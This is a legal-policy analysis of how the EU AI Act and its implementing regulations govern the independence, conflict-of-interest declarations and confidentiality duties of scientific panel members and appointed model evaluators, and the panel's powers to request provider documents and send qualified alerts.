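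According to the European Commission's guidance attached to the form, if a candidate answers "yes", Commission staff decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can refuse the appointment or appoint the person with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from discussing and voting on certain items. These restrictions partly make up for the narrow wording of Article 7(4) of the Panel Regulation, which does not cover voting.

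Some of the questions are so broad that the Commission will learn little from the answers. Candidates must declare research support both to themselves and to "the research entity" they belong to. Anyone at a large computer science department would almost certainly have to answer yes, whether the money funded a colleague's work or the candidate's own doctoral students. The Commission therefore has to rely on the descriptions candidates add, which are more useful the more detail they give.

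The panel's secretariat must publish members' declarations of interests on a Commission website "without undue delay". The European Commission's panel page has a single file with all members' biographies and declarations. Members must file a new declaration whenever their circumstances change. Article 68(4) of the Act also requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts.

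Three features make the published declarations less useful. The Commission asks search engines not to list the forms, so a search for a member's name should not turn one up. The guidance provides for publication only while the member serves, so a journalist in 2029 checking whether a former member had declared shares in a new employer might find nothing. Article 12 of the Panel Regulation, which lists what the secretariat must publish, does not mention restrictions on members, so a reader can learn that a member declared a grant but not whether the Commission then kept that member out of any work.

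The Proceedings Regulation also requires appointed experts to make a declaration "within the meaning of Article 10(3)", the paragraph on what to declare. It does not apply Article 10(4) on keeping declarations up to date or Article 12 on publishing them, and the Act's own publication rule applies to "experts on the scientific panel". An appointed expert from outside the panel therefore declares interests to the Commission, and nobody else has a right to see the declaration.

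Keeping the declarations secret during an evaluation is reasonable, because publishing an evaluator's name alongside a declared tie to one laboratory could reveal which model the Commission is examining. That reason no longer applies once the evaluation is over and its existence is known. The Commission could then publish the declarations without changing the regulation, and it would be wise to do so.

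The borrowed paragraph also fits organisations badly. It refers to experts' families, but the Commission may appoint a company with forty staff, and Article 3(1) requires a declaration only from "each appointed independent expert". The terms of the appointment will determine whether the company can file a single form or everyone who will work with the model has to file one.

### How a provider can object

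Article 3(5) of the Proceedings Regulation allows providers to send the Commission "reasoned observations" about the experts appointed to evaluate their model. These must concern the criteria in Article 92(2) of the AI Act, so a provider can argue that an expert lacks the right expertise, is not independent of a rival, or cannot work accurately and objectively. A provider cannot object to an expert for criticising the company unless it can argue that the criticism shows a lack of objectivity.

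The provider's right to submit observations is fairly weak. The provider can use it only against experts already appointed. Article 3 sets no deadline for observations and does not require the Commission to answer them or pause the evaluation. It also does not require the Commission to tell the provider who the experts are, though the provider cannot use the right without knowing this.

A provider also has limited information about an expert's ties. It knows its own contracts with the expert, but without access to the declaration it has to rely on public information about the expert's contracts with its competitors. It also has reason to challenge a demanding evaluator but not one who is too friendly to it. Civil society groups, other researchers and rival companies are the most likely to notice a friendly evaluator, but Article 3 gives none of them a right to object.

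### Ending an appointment

Under Article 3(6), the Commission may end an expert's appointment if the expert protects confidential information poorly, or if a provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" in a reasoned observation that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if a material change in the circumstances listed in Article 3(1) calls the expert's independence into "serious doubt", for example if a provider buys the evaluator's company.

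Article 3(6)(c) contains a drafting mistake. It refers to observations that a provider submitted "pursuant to paragraph 4", but the provider's right to submit observations is in paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 applies the Act's confidentiality rules to experts. The most likely explanation is that the paragraphs were renumbered late and one reference was missed. A court would almost certainly read the reference as paragraph 5, because paragraph 4 does not provide for any observations. The Commission should still correct the mistake, because an expert who lost an appointment could otherwise argue that the ground does not apply.

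A more serious gap concerns ties that already existed at the appointment. Suppose an expert hides a consultancy contract with the provider, and the Commission finds out halfway through the evaluation. The ground of "material change" does not fit well, because nothing has changed since the appointment. The ground of a provider's observation does not fit either, because the provider has submitted nothing and will not do so if the contract suits it. The Commission could probably still act under the terms of the appointment or the general rules on decisions obtained through false information. The position is simpler for panel members, because Article 10(5) of the Panel Regulation allows dismissal for any failure to meet the duties on independence and declarations, including an incomplete form.

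The high standard of proof for a provider's objection, "manifestly and unequivocally", could also work against the Commission. It lets the Commission keep an expert whose independence can reasonably be questioned. But when the EU courts review whether a procedure was objectively impartial, they ask whether there were enough guarantees to rule out any legitimate doubt about bias. An expert can easily survive an objection under Article 3(6)(c) and still give a court grounds for such a doubt. If the objection looks at all plausible, the Commission would do better to replace the expert early than to defend the choice after issuing a fine.

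### The medicines and food agencies

Other EU bodies have dealt with the same problem for much longer. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies on outside scientists to assess drugs, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relies on them to assess risks in food. In both fields, industry pays for much of the research. Uuk (2026) compared the two agencies' rules with the Commission's draft of the Proceedings Regulation in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute.

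The EMA restricts committee members and experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and strategic advice, even without a contract or payment, including lectures organised by companies and seats on advisory boards and steering committees. EFSA requires experts to declare their interests over the past five years, such as investments, employment, consultancy, advisory bodies, research funding and intellectual property. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

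The EMA's three-year period limits what a scientist may do, while EFSA's five-year period, as Uuk describes it, determines what a scientist must disclose. The scientific panel already matches EFSA on disclosure, because its form has the same five-year period and nearly the same headings. Its restrictions are weaker than the EMA's because Article 10 does not cover past jobs.

The rules for appointed experts are weaker than either agency's. The Commission has to consider a period of at least 12 months, the declaration has no set period, and publication is optional. Yet these experts may handle a model's weights, and their findings could support a fine, so one would expect them to face the stricter rules.

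### The dispute over the draft

In comments from April 2026, Uuk identified several gaps in the draft. The draft concentrated on formal contracts and omitted research funding, computing access, advisory boards and "institutional dependencies". It required the Commission only to take the criteria into account and set no clear procedure for applying them. It also required panel members, but not experts, to declare their interests.

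The final regulation closed the last of these gaps by requiring a declaration. It also includes a power to end appointments, but a weaker version than Uuk had asked for. Uuk wanted the Commission to be required to revoke an appointment if an expert's independence was compromised or reasonably appeared to be, or if the expert had failed to disclose a material conflict. Experts who noticed a problem themselves would have had to report it and step back from the evaluation. Under the final text, the Commission "may" end an appointment, and only on the grounds in Article 3(6).

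The final text omits other proposals. The list of factors does not name research funding, computing access or advisory boards, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish experts' declarations. It also does not ban experts from working for a provider in the 12 months after an appointment. Uuk had proposed such a ban to stop experts from writing favourable assessments in the hope of a job.

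Few other submissions seem to have pressed the point. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), whose members' clients use general-purpose models to price insurance and manage risk, strongly supported the draft articles on experts and commented on the experts' technical and statistical expertise. The technology industry was less satisfied with the draft as a whole. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) said it needed "significant improvements".

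The main argument against stricter rules is that they would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the negotiations over the Act, made this argument in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), while the Commission was still choosing the panel's members. He wrote that the best researchers often have links with industry through grants, contracts for adversarial testing or policy work. He considers this acceptable as long as enough members have no such links and the panel is "impartial as a group".

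That standard is reasonable for a body of 60 that needs a majority of its members to send a qualified alert, but not for an evaluation. If the Commission appoints two people to test a model and one of them has a tie, there may be nobody to balance that person.

ICCL argued that experts with conflicts of interest should be excluded, quoting David Michaels, a former American safety regulator, who held that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The group said that managing conflicts case by case was bound to fail because AI companies had spent years cultivating academics and think tanks. It expected no shortage of candidates, since the EU and its member states already fund leading academics. Anyone with a conflict could join the Advisory Forum instead.

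Zenner reported that hundreds of people had applied for the panel's 60 seats, which gives some support to ICCL's position because the Commission could be selective. But testing models takes different skills from advising on them. Far fewer people have run dangerous-capability tests on the most advanced models, and most of them learned how at a laboratory or at an organisation to which laboratories gave access. FAR.AI's place on two lots of the Commission's 2025 tender also suggests this.

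Uuk criticised the draft as too weak, but proposed counting only current ties until 2 August 2028 so that people could move straight from an AI laboratory into evaluation work. After that date, a conflicting tie to any provider in the 12 months before appointment would automatically exclude an expert. Ties from one to three years before appointment would count only if they were with the provider of the model under evaluation, and even then would not necessarily disqualify the expert.

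This is better designed than the rule the Commission adopted, because it admits experienced people now and gives everyone notice of when entry will become more restricted. The small pool of experts is a good reason not to exclude people for their past, but it doesn't justify keeping declarations private or rejecting a brief restriction on later employment. That restriction would put off some candidates, but publishing declarations would have almost no drawbacks.

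### Three hard cases

The table shows what would happen 11 months and 13 months after an engineer left a laboratory whose newest model the Commission wants to test. It compares the rules in force with the alternatives.

| Rule | 11 months after leaving | 13 months after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Panel Regulation | May sit on the panel | May sit on the panel |
| Proceedings Regulation | Commission must weigh the old job, but may still appoint | Commission may weigh the old job, but need not |
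| Uuk's proposal until August 2028 | May test the model | May test the model |
| Uuk's proposal after August 2028 | Excluded | Commission must weigh the old job |
| EMA's three-year period, if it applied to AI | Restricted | Restricted |

Miles Brundage, one of the panel's two American members, left OpenAI in October 2024, less than 11 months before applications closed. The panel's independence test has no waiting period, so his recent employment there did not disqualify him. He had been gone for about 19 months when the Commission appointed him in June 2026.

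For appointed experts, the 12-month cutoff matters less than it may seem, because the Commission can look further back and the expert's declaration should mention a relevant job whether or not it falls within that period. The 12 months are counted back from the evaluation, not from the appointment. If the Commission appointed an engineer 11 months after they left such a job and began testing two months later, the job would fall outside the period the Commission must check.

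But the engineer may have other contracts with the laboratory besides the employment contract. People who leave laboratories usually remain under a confidentiality agreement, and some hold shares or options under company terms. Those contracts are still in force after 13 months, so the Commission would have to consider them under Article 3(1). They could even breach Article 10 of the Panel Regulation if they restricted what a panel member could say about the company. It is therefore more sensible to consider what the engineer still owes the laboratory or stands to gain from it, because the date of departure is a poor guide to either.

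An academic might get free credits from a provider so that her research group can run experiments on its models. How the tests apply to her depends on details that have little to do with her independence. If she accepted the provider's terms herself, she has a contract, which falls under both tests. If her university signed the agreement, she may have none. A colleague who pays for the same access also has a contract, even though the provider gave him nothing for free.

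Article 3(1) also refers to shared "resources", but credits are closer to a gift than to something the expert and the provider share. The Commission could and should read the term broadly, because the real problem is dependence. A group whose next three papers need the provider's models has reason to stay on good terms with it, while a few hundred euros' worth of credits that ran out last year are unlikely to sway anyone. The panel's form distinguishes these cases better than either test, because experts use it to describe non-monetary support and give its dates. Before appointing the expert, the Commission could require her to give up the credits for the duration of her appointment, or replace them with its own funding.

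The hardest case is an employee of a non-profit that tests models for laboratories. These employees have experience that the Commission needs, and Zenner argued that the panel needed such evaluators. Several members come from research and testing organisations outside universities. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and both organisations have tested models for developers.

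The panel test covers only the member's own job and contracts. An employee of a testing organisation therefore passes even if a laboratory's fees pay part of their salary, because the laboratory's contract is with the organisation. The declaration form is stricter. Members list their employer and any support their research entity has received, and the Commission can then keep them from working on that laboratory's models.

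FAR.AI also leads one of the consortia that the AI Office pays to develop evaluations. This ties it to the Commission, but the independence test for panel members covers only ties to providers.

For an evaluation, the result of the independence check may depend on whom the Commission names as the expert. If it appoints a non-profit, it must consider every contract the organisation has had with any provider in at least the past 12 months. If it appoints one of the non-profit's employees as an individual, perhaps because the employee is a panel member and needs no new selection procedure, there are no contracts between "the expert" and providers to consider, even though the person, the skills and the source of the salary are the same.

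Evaluators can depend on developers for more than money. Non-profit evaluators usually get access to a model on the developer's terms. Uuk quotes METR, a non-profit that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, as noting that it had "limited access" to information it needed to interpret its results. An organisation that needs a developer to invite it back has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it charges nothing.

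Article 3(1) covers shared "personnel" and "resources" as well as contracts, and it does not stop the Commission from applying these factors to the employer of the person it appoints. Doing so would prevent the choice of appointee from deciding whether the independence requirement is met.

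## The duty of confidentiality

An expert who tests a model for the Commission may handle its weights, its source code or prompts that defeat its safeguards. A competitor could profit from the weights, and the prompts would help anyone trying to misuse the model. Panel members will usually see less of this material, but they can also receive a provider's internal documents. Several layers of EU law therefore require both groups to keep what they learn secret.

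| Layer | Panel members | Appointed experts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 78 of the Act | Applies | Applies, including its rules on requesting, securing and deleting data |
| Article 339 of the Treaty | Applies through the Panel Regulation | Applies through the Proceedings Regulation |
| The Commission's two security decisions | Apply through the Panel Regulation | Apply through the decisions' own scope |
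| Signed declaration of confidentiality | Compulsory and public | No set form, but experts must "commit" to confidentiality |
| Security protocols | Needed for access to documents obtained from providers | The Commission must assess them before appointment |

### Article 78 of the Act

The general rule, *Article 78*, has applied since 2 August 2025 (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). It covers the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the organisations that certify some high-risk systems) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. The last group includes panel members and appointed experts, whether individuals or companies.

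Article 78 protects intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. It also protects inspections, investigations and audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Because most of these interests do not belong to the provider, an expert would still need the Commission's agreement to discuss an open investigation even if the provider waived confidentiality for its own trade secrets.

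Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. Article 3(4) of the European Commission's Proceedings Regulation extends these rules to appointed experts, with any adjustments their role requires. An expert therefore may not request material out of scientific curiosity or keep a copy of a model's weights for a later paper.

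A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised Article 78 for setting regulators a disproportionately high threshold, because the Act does not define "strictly necessary". The post applies the phrase to disclosure, but Article 78(2) uses it to limit what authorities may request. The criticism is still partly relevant to evaluations. A provider unwilling to hand over its model weights can argue that the Commission could answer its question through an ordinary interface, and the Act has no test for deciding whether this is true.

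The duty to delete causes a practical problem if the evaluation might lead to a fine. The Commission has five years to impose one, and its investigative steps can extend that to ten years, or longer if there is a court case. The provider may dispute the test results during that time, and someone has to be able to show how the expert obtained them. Article 3(2) of the Proceedings Regulation requires experts to keep sensitive information both confidential and available to the Commission. It would be sensible for the expert to give the Commission the logs and results and then delete every other copy, though the regulation does not include this instruction.

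### Professional secrecy under the Treaty

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) prohibits members of the EU institutions, members of committees, and officials and other servants of the Union from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, "even after their duties have ceased". The Treaty's main example is information about companies, their business relations and their costs.

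Article 339 TFEU binds members of EU institutions, members of committees, and EU officials and other servants. A laboratory under contract to the Commission is none of these, and it is debatable whether the scientific panel is a "committee". Both implementing regulations require experts to comply with Article 339, so the duty applies whether or not they fall into one of these categories. The EU set the same requirement for outside experts in the working groups of its cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Better Regulation, *Article 27 Confidentiality*, 2019).

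The duty continues after a panel member's term ends, for as long as the provider's information remains secret. The Treaty does not define professional secrecy, but the EU's General Court did so in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* in 2006. To qualify, information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interests that could be harmed must objectively deserve protection. The weights of an unreleased model meet these conditions, but a trick for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards that users have already posted online does not, even if an expert found it independently during an evaluation.

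### Sensitive and classified information

*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015) contains the European Commission's general security rules. They apply to service providers, their staff, and anyone with access to information the Commission handles. They therefore cover appointed experts, although the Proceedings Regulation does not mention the decision. The Panel Regulation makes the decision directly binding on panel members.

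Information under professional secrecy counts as "sensitive non-classified information". The Commission may release it only to people who need to know it, and can mark it and attach handling instructions. Panel members, including the chair, therefore cannot see an evaluation file unless they need to know what it contains. The decision also allows authorised security staff to run background checks on anyone within its scope before giving them access, so the Commission can vet a testing company's employees individually as well as checking the company itself.

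The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) has stricter rules for classified information. Its opening chapter, *Basic Principles and Minimum Standards*, sets four levels (Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) based on how badly disclosure would damage the EU or its member states. A provider's trade secret is therefore not classified merely because it is valuable, but a test showing that a model gives real help with a biological weapon might well be.

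Classification would change who could work on such a test. Commission staff need a security authorisation to handle information classified Confidential or above, and this authorisation depends on an assurance from a member state's authorities. Its definition covers officials, other servants and seconded national experts, so a professor on the panel would need clearance by some other route. That would probably be hardest for the 13 panel members who are not nationals of an EU member state. Experts also could not declassify their own results without the written consent of the originator, normally the institution under whose authority the document was produced.

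### The declaration and the security check

Under Article 13 of the European Commission's Panel Regulation, members may not divulge confidential information that they acquire through their work on the panel or other activities under the regulation, and they must sign a declaration to this effect. The Commission reports that all 60 members signed one before starting work, along with a declaration committing them to the public interest.

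Members of the scientific panel have to recognise confidential information themselves. The Commission's older Scientific Committees had an easier rule. The *Principles* chapter of the decision that governed them required members and outside experts to keep information secret "when they are informed that it is confidential". A panel member who hears a provider's safety staff describe an unreleased model must keep the description secret even if nobody says it is confidential. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by marking documents and stating at the start of a meeting what members may repeat.

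The Proceedings Regulation puts more weight on security for appointed experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must "take into account and assess" whether the expert has, or has access to, internal and external information security protocols. Because access counts, a panel member with only a university laptop can still qualify by working on a secure system that belongs to the Commission, an employer or another organisation.

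Article 3 does not set a security standard or say that weak protocols disqualify an expert. A single standard would be hard to set, because an expert who reads a provider's test reports needs much less protection than a team that holds the model's weights. But the Commission has not published how much protection each level of access requires, so a small laboratory cannot tell how much to spend on security before applying. Experts must maintain their security protocols only during their appointment, but their duty of secrecy continues afterwards. Prompt deletion is important because no protocol covers confidential data left on an old hard drive after the appointment ends.

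### Sanctions for a breach

The Commission can dismiss a panel member who breaks the rules and take other "appropriate measures", which the Panel Regulation does not list. It can also end an expert's appointment for protecting information poorly, even if nothing has leaked. Dismissal and ending an appointment work only while the person holds the post, so neither can be used against a former member who sells a secret.

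EU law sets no criminal penalty for experts who leak confidential information obtained under the Act, although the EU can require member states to make certain conduct a crime. The Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to providers, and its national penalties apply to "operators", such as providers and deployers of AI systems, not to experts. Commission Decision 2015/443 mentions disciplinary action under the Staff Regulations, but these govern EU officials and are of little use against outside experts such as professors. The Decision also allows for national criminal proceedings and contractual remedies, but does not create an offence.

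The remaining sanctions therefore come from national law and contracts. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires every member state to let companies sue people who disclose trade secrets in breach of a duty of confidentiality, and courts can award damages and prohibit further disclosure. Some member states, including Germany, also punish certain disclosures as crimes, so whether an expert could go to prison for a leak depends on the country.

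If the Commission hired the expert through a tender, it can also enforce the contract, and the EU's Financial Regulation allows the Commission to exclude a contractor from future EU contracts for grave professional misconduct. For a company that depends on public contracts, exclusion might be worse than damages. Only the Commission can use these remedies, because the provider is not a party to the contract.

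Outside experts are also more exposed to lawsuits than the officials they work alongside. Protocol No 7 to the EU treaties gives officials and other servants immunity from legal proceedings for acts in their official capacity, even after they leave office, but the article granting this immunity does not name outside experts. If an official and an appointed expert carelessly sent the same confidential file from a provider to the wrong address, the provider could probably sue only the expert personally.

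The provider can also claim against the EU itself. The leading case was brought by an informant, Stanley Adams, a Maltese executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In 1973 he gave the Commission documents about the company's anti-competitive practices. The Commission passed copies to Roche companies during its investigation, and Roche used them to identify him. Commission officials learned that Roche was planning a criminal complaint against the informant but did not warn Adams. The Swiss authorities arrested him when he entered the country, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. *The price of whistle blowing* (2012) describes his claim as one of the first actions for damages against the European Community.

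In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality and had to compensate Adams for half of his loss. He did not receive the full amount because he had also been careless: he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, and he had gone back to Switzerland. The duty came from Article 214 of the European Economic Community treaty, which had almost the same wording as the current Article 339. The Court applied it to information from individuals, although the article gives information about companies as its main example. A company whose secrets leaked would therefore fit the wording more closely than Adams did.

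The provider would still have to link the leak to the Commission. The Treaty makes the Union liable for damage caused by its institutions and servants, but no court has yet decided whether that includes an evaluator appointed under Article 92. It helps the provider that the Commission appoints these experts to act "on its behalf" and must assess their security. If the Commission skipped that assessment, the provider could base its claim on the Commission's own failure, so the Commission has good reason to document every assessment.

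A dispute over translation software is closer to what an AI provider might face. The company Systran complained that the Commission had disclosed its know-how to an outside contractor working on the Commission's version of Systran's software. The General Court treated the case as one of non-contractual liability and awarded Systran about €12 million, as the Court of Justice of the European Union reported in 2010. The Court of Justice annulled the award in *European Commission v Systran SA* (2013). According to its press release, *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-103/11 P* (2013), the General Court should have declined jurisdiction because the many contracts between the two sides assigned their disputes to national courts.

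A provider that gives access to its model under a Commission decision has no contract with the Commission, so it should be able to sue in the EU courts. If it negotiates a voluntary access agreement, it may have to sue in whichever national court the agreement names.

### After the evaluation

Neither regulation gives an appointed expert a right to publish findings. The expert can discuss any results the Commission publishes. Unpublished findings are confidential, both because they may reveal a provider's secrets and because they belong to an investigation. An expert could later test the released model through a normal account and publish the results. The provider might then claim that the expert knew where to look only because of the evaluation, and the expert would need dated notes to show otherwise.

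An expert who brings a technique for measuring deception to an evaluation can reuse it afterwards, along with any improvements made during the work. But the expert's papers must leave out prompts that would disclose confidential details of a provider's safety filters, as well as questions from the Commission's private tests. An expert may also want to keep a method from the provider, whose lawyers can see the Commission's file once the Commission has issued preliminary findings. Article 9 of the Proceedings Regulation protects the business secrets of any person, so a testing company can ask the Commission to redact its own. The Commission can set a deadline for this and may treat the material as non-confidential if the company misses it.

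An appointed expert who finds a flaw that other developers' models probably share may not alert those developers, or even fellow panel members with no need to know. Any warning has to go through the AI Office. Article 78(4) preserves the right of the Commission and national authorities to issue warnings, and Article 78(5) lets them share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements. This arrangement depends on the AI Office acting quickly, because the expert has no independent right to warn anyone.

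Experts may give the press their general views on AI, including criticism of the Commission or of a company, as long as they do not draw on what they learned in confidence. Confirming that the Commission is testing a particular model would usually breach the duty. Declining to comment is safer than denying a test, because once an expert has denied one, a later refusal to comment looks like confirmation.

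A change of employer is harder to police. If the Commission starts proceedings, a provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file under strict terms. If one of them joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. The Commission's own evaluators, who may have handled the model's weights, have no equivalent duty under the Proceedings Regulation. The Commission could include the same three-year rule in its appointment terms, and there seems to be little reason to ask less of its own experts than of the provider's.

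The main exception to secrecy is for reporting wrongdoing. Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. But the exception applies only to Article 78's protection of trade secrets and intellectual property, not to its protection of investigations, security or classified information. An expert who gave a newspaper proof that a provider had falsified its safety tests might have a defence against the provider but could still lose the appointment.

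Article 87 of the Act, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, gives stronger protection by applying the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors. They are generally expected to report to an authority before going public. They may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive does not override the rules on classified information.

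This scheme fits two situations badly. The first is when a model is dangerous but its provider has not broken the law, so there may be no breach to report. A panel member can still press for a qualified alert, but an expert from outside the panel can only keep writing to the AI Office. The second is when the expert's complaint is that the AI Office suppressed a finding. According to *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026), the office accepts anonymous reports from people professionally connected to a provider, but those reports would go to the body the expert is complaining about. The expert might do better to approach the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

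### The panel's duty to publish

Although confidentiality is the default for individual experts, Article 12 of the Panel Regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations "without undue delay", except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The Commission's page on the panel listed no opinions in early November 2026.

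The exception for trade secrets is reasonable, and a careful rapporteur can usually work around it by putting the sensitive details in an annex. The exception for strategic interests is more worrying because the regulation does not define the term. Some officials might think that finding a leading European model unsafe would harm the EU's strategic interests. Because the secretariat is part of the Commission, the Commission would decide whether to withhold advice that embarrassed it.

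The European Commission's 2025 call for panel members had a more precise rule, which allowed exceptions only for the interests listed in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. Under that law, an institution must release the parts of a document that do not need protection, and a public interest in disclosure can override a company's commercial interests. The panel can press for the same approach in its rules of procedure, which must give effect to Article 12, but it can adopt them only with the secretariat's agreement. Anyone refused an opinion can also request it under Regulation 1049/2001 and, if refused again, challenge that decision in court.

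Article 12 does not specify whether members may publish a dissent. Members take no instructions, so one who disagrees with a published opinion should be free to explain why, using public information. If the secretariat withheld the opinion, a public dissent could easily reveal its contents.

### Access in exchange for silence

A credible duty of secrecy should lead providers to hand over more information. They cannot lawfully refuse a valid access decision, but they can interpret it narrowly, raise objections and answer slowly, and the risk of leaks is their best justification for doing so. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) argued that members' professional secrecy under Article 339 was sufficient protection, and that the Commission should delete the references to trade secrets from the rules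 on panel requests for help. The Commission kept the instruction to give "due regard" to trade secrets when the panel asks for a provider's documents, and added separate safeguards for handling them.

ICCL was right that a duty of secrecy should count in favour of access. But the sanctions for breaching it are too uneven for the duty to replace every other safeguard, especially after a member has left the panel. Limiting a sensitive file to the few people working on it does little to hinder the panel, provided the AI Office does not use trade secrets as a reason to refuse the file altogether.

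The duty is harder on researchers. Academic careers depend on publications, and a doctoral student who spends six months on a confidential evaluation may have nothing to publish from it. University groups also face legal risk without the immunity that officials have. Commercial testing firms are used to confidentiality and can insure against claims, so strict secrecy will tend to push the work towards them, although universities have much of the relevant expertise. Secrecy also prevents other scientists from checking the evaluation methods.

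Without changing either regulation, the Commission can make it easier for experts to publish their methods. Its appointment terms could allow publication after a review limited to genuine secrets, with a deadline of perhaps 90 days so that a slow reply does not block publication. Experts could also develop a test on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and publish that work before applying the test to a provider's confidential model.

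## What the scientific panel can request and set in motion

The scientific panel mostly gives advice when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. It also has two formal powers over general-purpose models. With the support of 20 of its 60 members, it can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a provider. With 31, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model. In both cases the AI Office decides what happens next.

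### The panel's tasks

Article 68(3) of the Act lists eight tasks. Five concern general-purpose models and the systems built on them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets them out:

- alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks;
- helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating capabilities, including benchmarks;
- advising on which models pose systemic risk;
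- advising on the classification of other general-purpose models and systems;
- helping to develop tools and templates.

The other three concern market surveillance. Members help national authorities on request and assist with cross-border work, such as joint investigations by several countries. According to the European Commission's (2025) call for applicants, they also support the AI Office in the "Union safeguard procedure", which the Commission uses to settle disputes when one member state restricts an AI system and another objects.

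Individual members of the 60-person panel carry out these tasks. For each one, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, and it must ask members before appointing them. Under this scheme, national authorities must apply to the AI Office rather than approach members directly. The Office considers the panel's capacity and whether other countries would still get their share of its time.

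Members can also gather evidence for a task fairly easily by requesting a hearing. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one with companies, researchers or other interested parties. The conclusions must be public. Attendance is voluntary, so a hearing is not much use for finding out what a provider wants to keep private.

### Asking for a provider's documents

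Neither the scientific panel nor its rapporteurs can demand information from a model provider. If a rapporteur is advising on whether a model could run cyberattacks, for example, and the provider's unpublished test results would probably settle the question, the panel has to ask the Commission to request them. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's Panel Regulation set out the steps.

1. The rapporteur writes a request that names the three people on the task and explains its purpose. It must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the material, and that it asks for no more than the task needs.
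2. At least one third of the panel's members authorise the rapporteur to send it. That is 20 people when every seat is full.
3. The AI Office assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the provider's trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from the day it receives a complete request. If it asks the rapporteur for more information, the request is incomplete until the answer arrives.
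4. If the AI Office agrees, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to send the request to the provider. If it disagrees, it must give the panel its reasons.
5. Before seeing anything, the rapporteur declares in writing that they will use the material only for the stated purpose, and describes how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.
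6. The rapporteur and contributors read the material through a secure system for a limited time, which they can ask to extend.

The two-week limit covers only the AI Office's decision. The provider then needs time to reply, so a rapporteur is unlikely to receive documents within a month of starting to collect signatures. The AI Office can also refuse at two points, and it could in principle obtain the documents for its own use and deny them to the panel on security grounds.

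At the first step, the rapporteur has to show that a refusal "will prevent" them from carrying out the task, not merely make the advice worse. Few requests would pass on a literal reading, because a rapporteur can almost always write some advice from public sources, even if it is poor. The AI Office will presumably read the condition as requiring only that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing the task properly, but it does not have to.

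Members who start preparing an alert on their own initiative also have no way to ask for documents unless the Commission agrees to make one of them a rapporteur. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can make a request, and the secretariat is part of the Commission. This restriction fits poorly with Recital 163 of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* and explains that the request mechanism exists to give the panel the information it needs for its alerts. The Commission could fix the problem without changing any rule by appointing a rapporteur whenever a few members bring it a plausible concern.

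Even a successful request yields only documents and written answers. The rapporteur might receive test reports, risk assessments or a description of the model's safeguards, but cannot run the model, inspect its weights or repeat a test. The Commission would have to order an evaluation for that. Panel members can try the public version of a model like any other customer, but this reveals little about an unreleased version or one with its safeguards switched off.

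Documents are still useful. A specialist can often see from a test report that the provider gave the model too few attempts or poor tools, and that a reassuring score therefore means very little. But if the provider never ran the right test, there is no report to read. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories make the related complaint that the Act's heaviest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

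### Sending a qualified alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" one of two things about a general-purpose model:

- that it poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"; or
- that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

The risk ground applies to any general-purpose model, regardless of how much computing power went into it. "Concrete identifiable" excludes general worries about the technology's direction, and "at Union level" presumably excludes problems confined to one company or country. A finding that a popular model reliably helps novices break into hospital networks would qualify.

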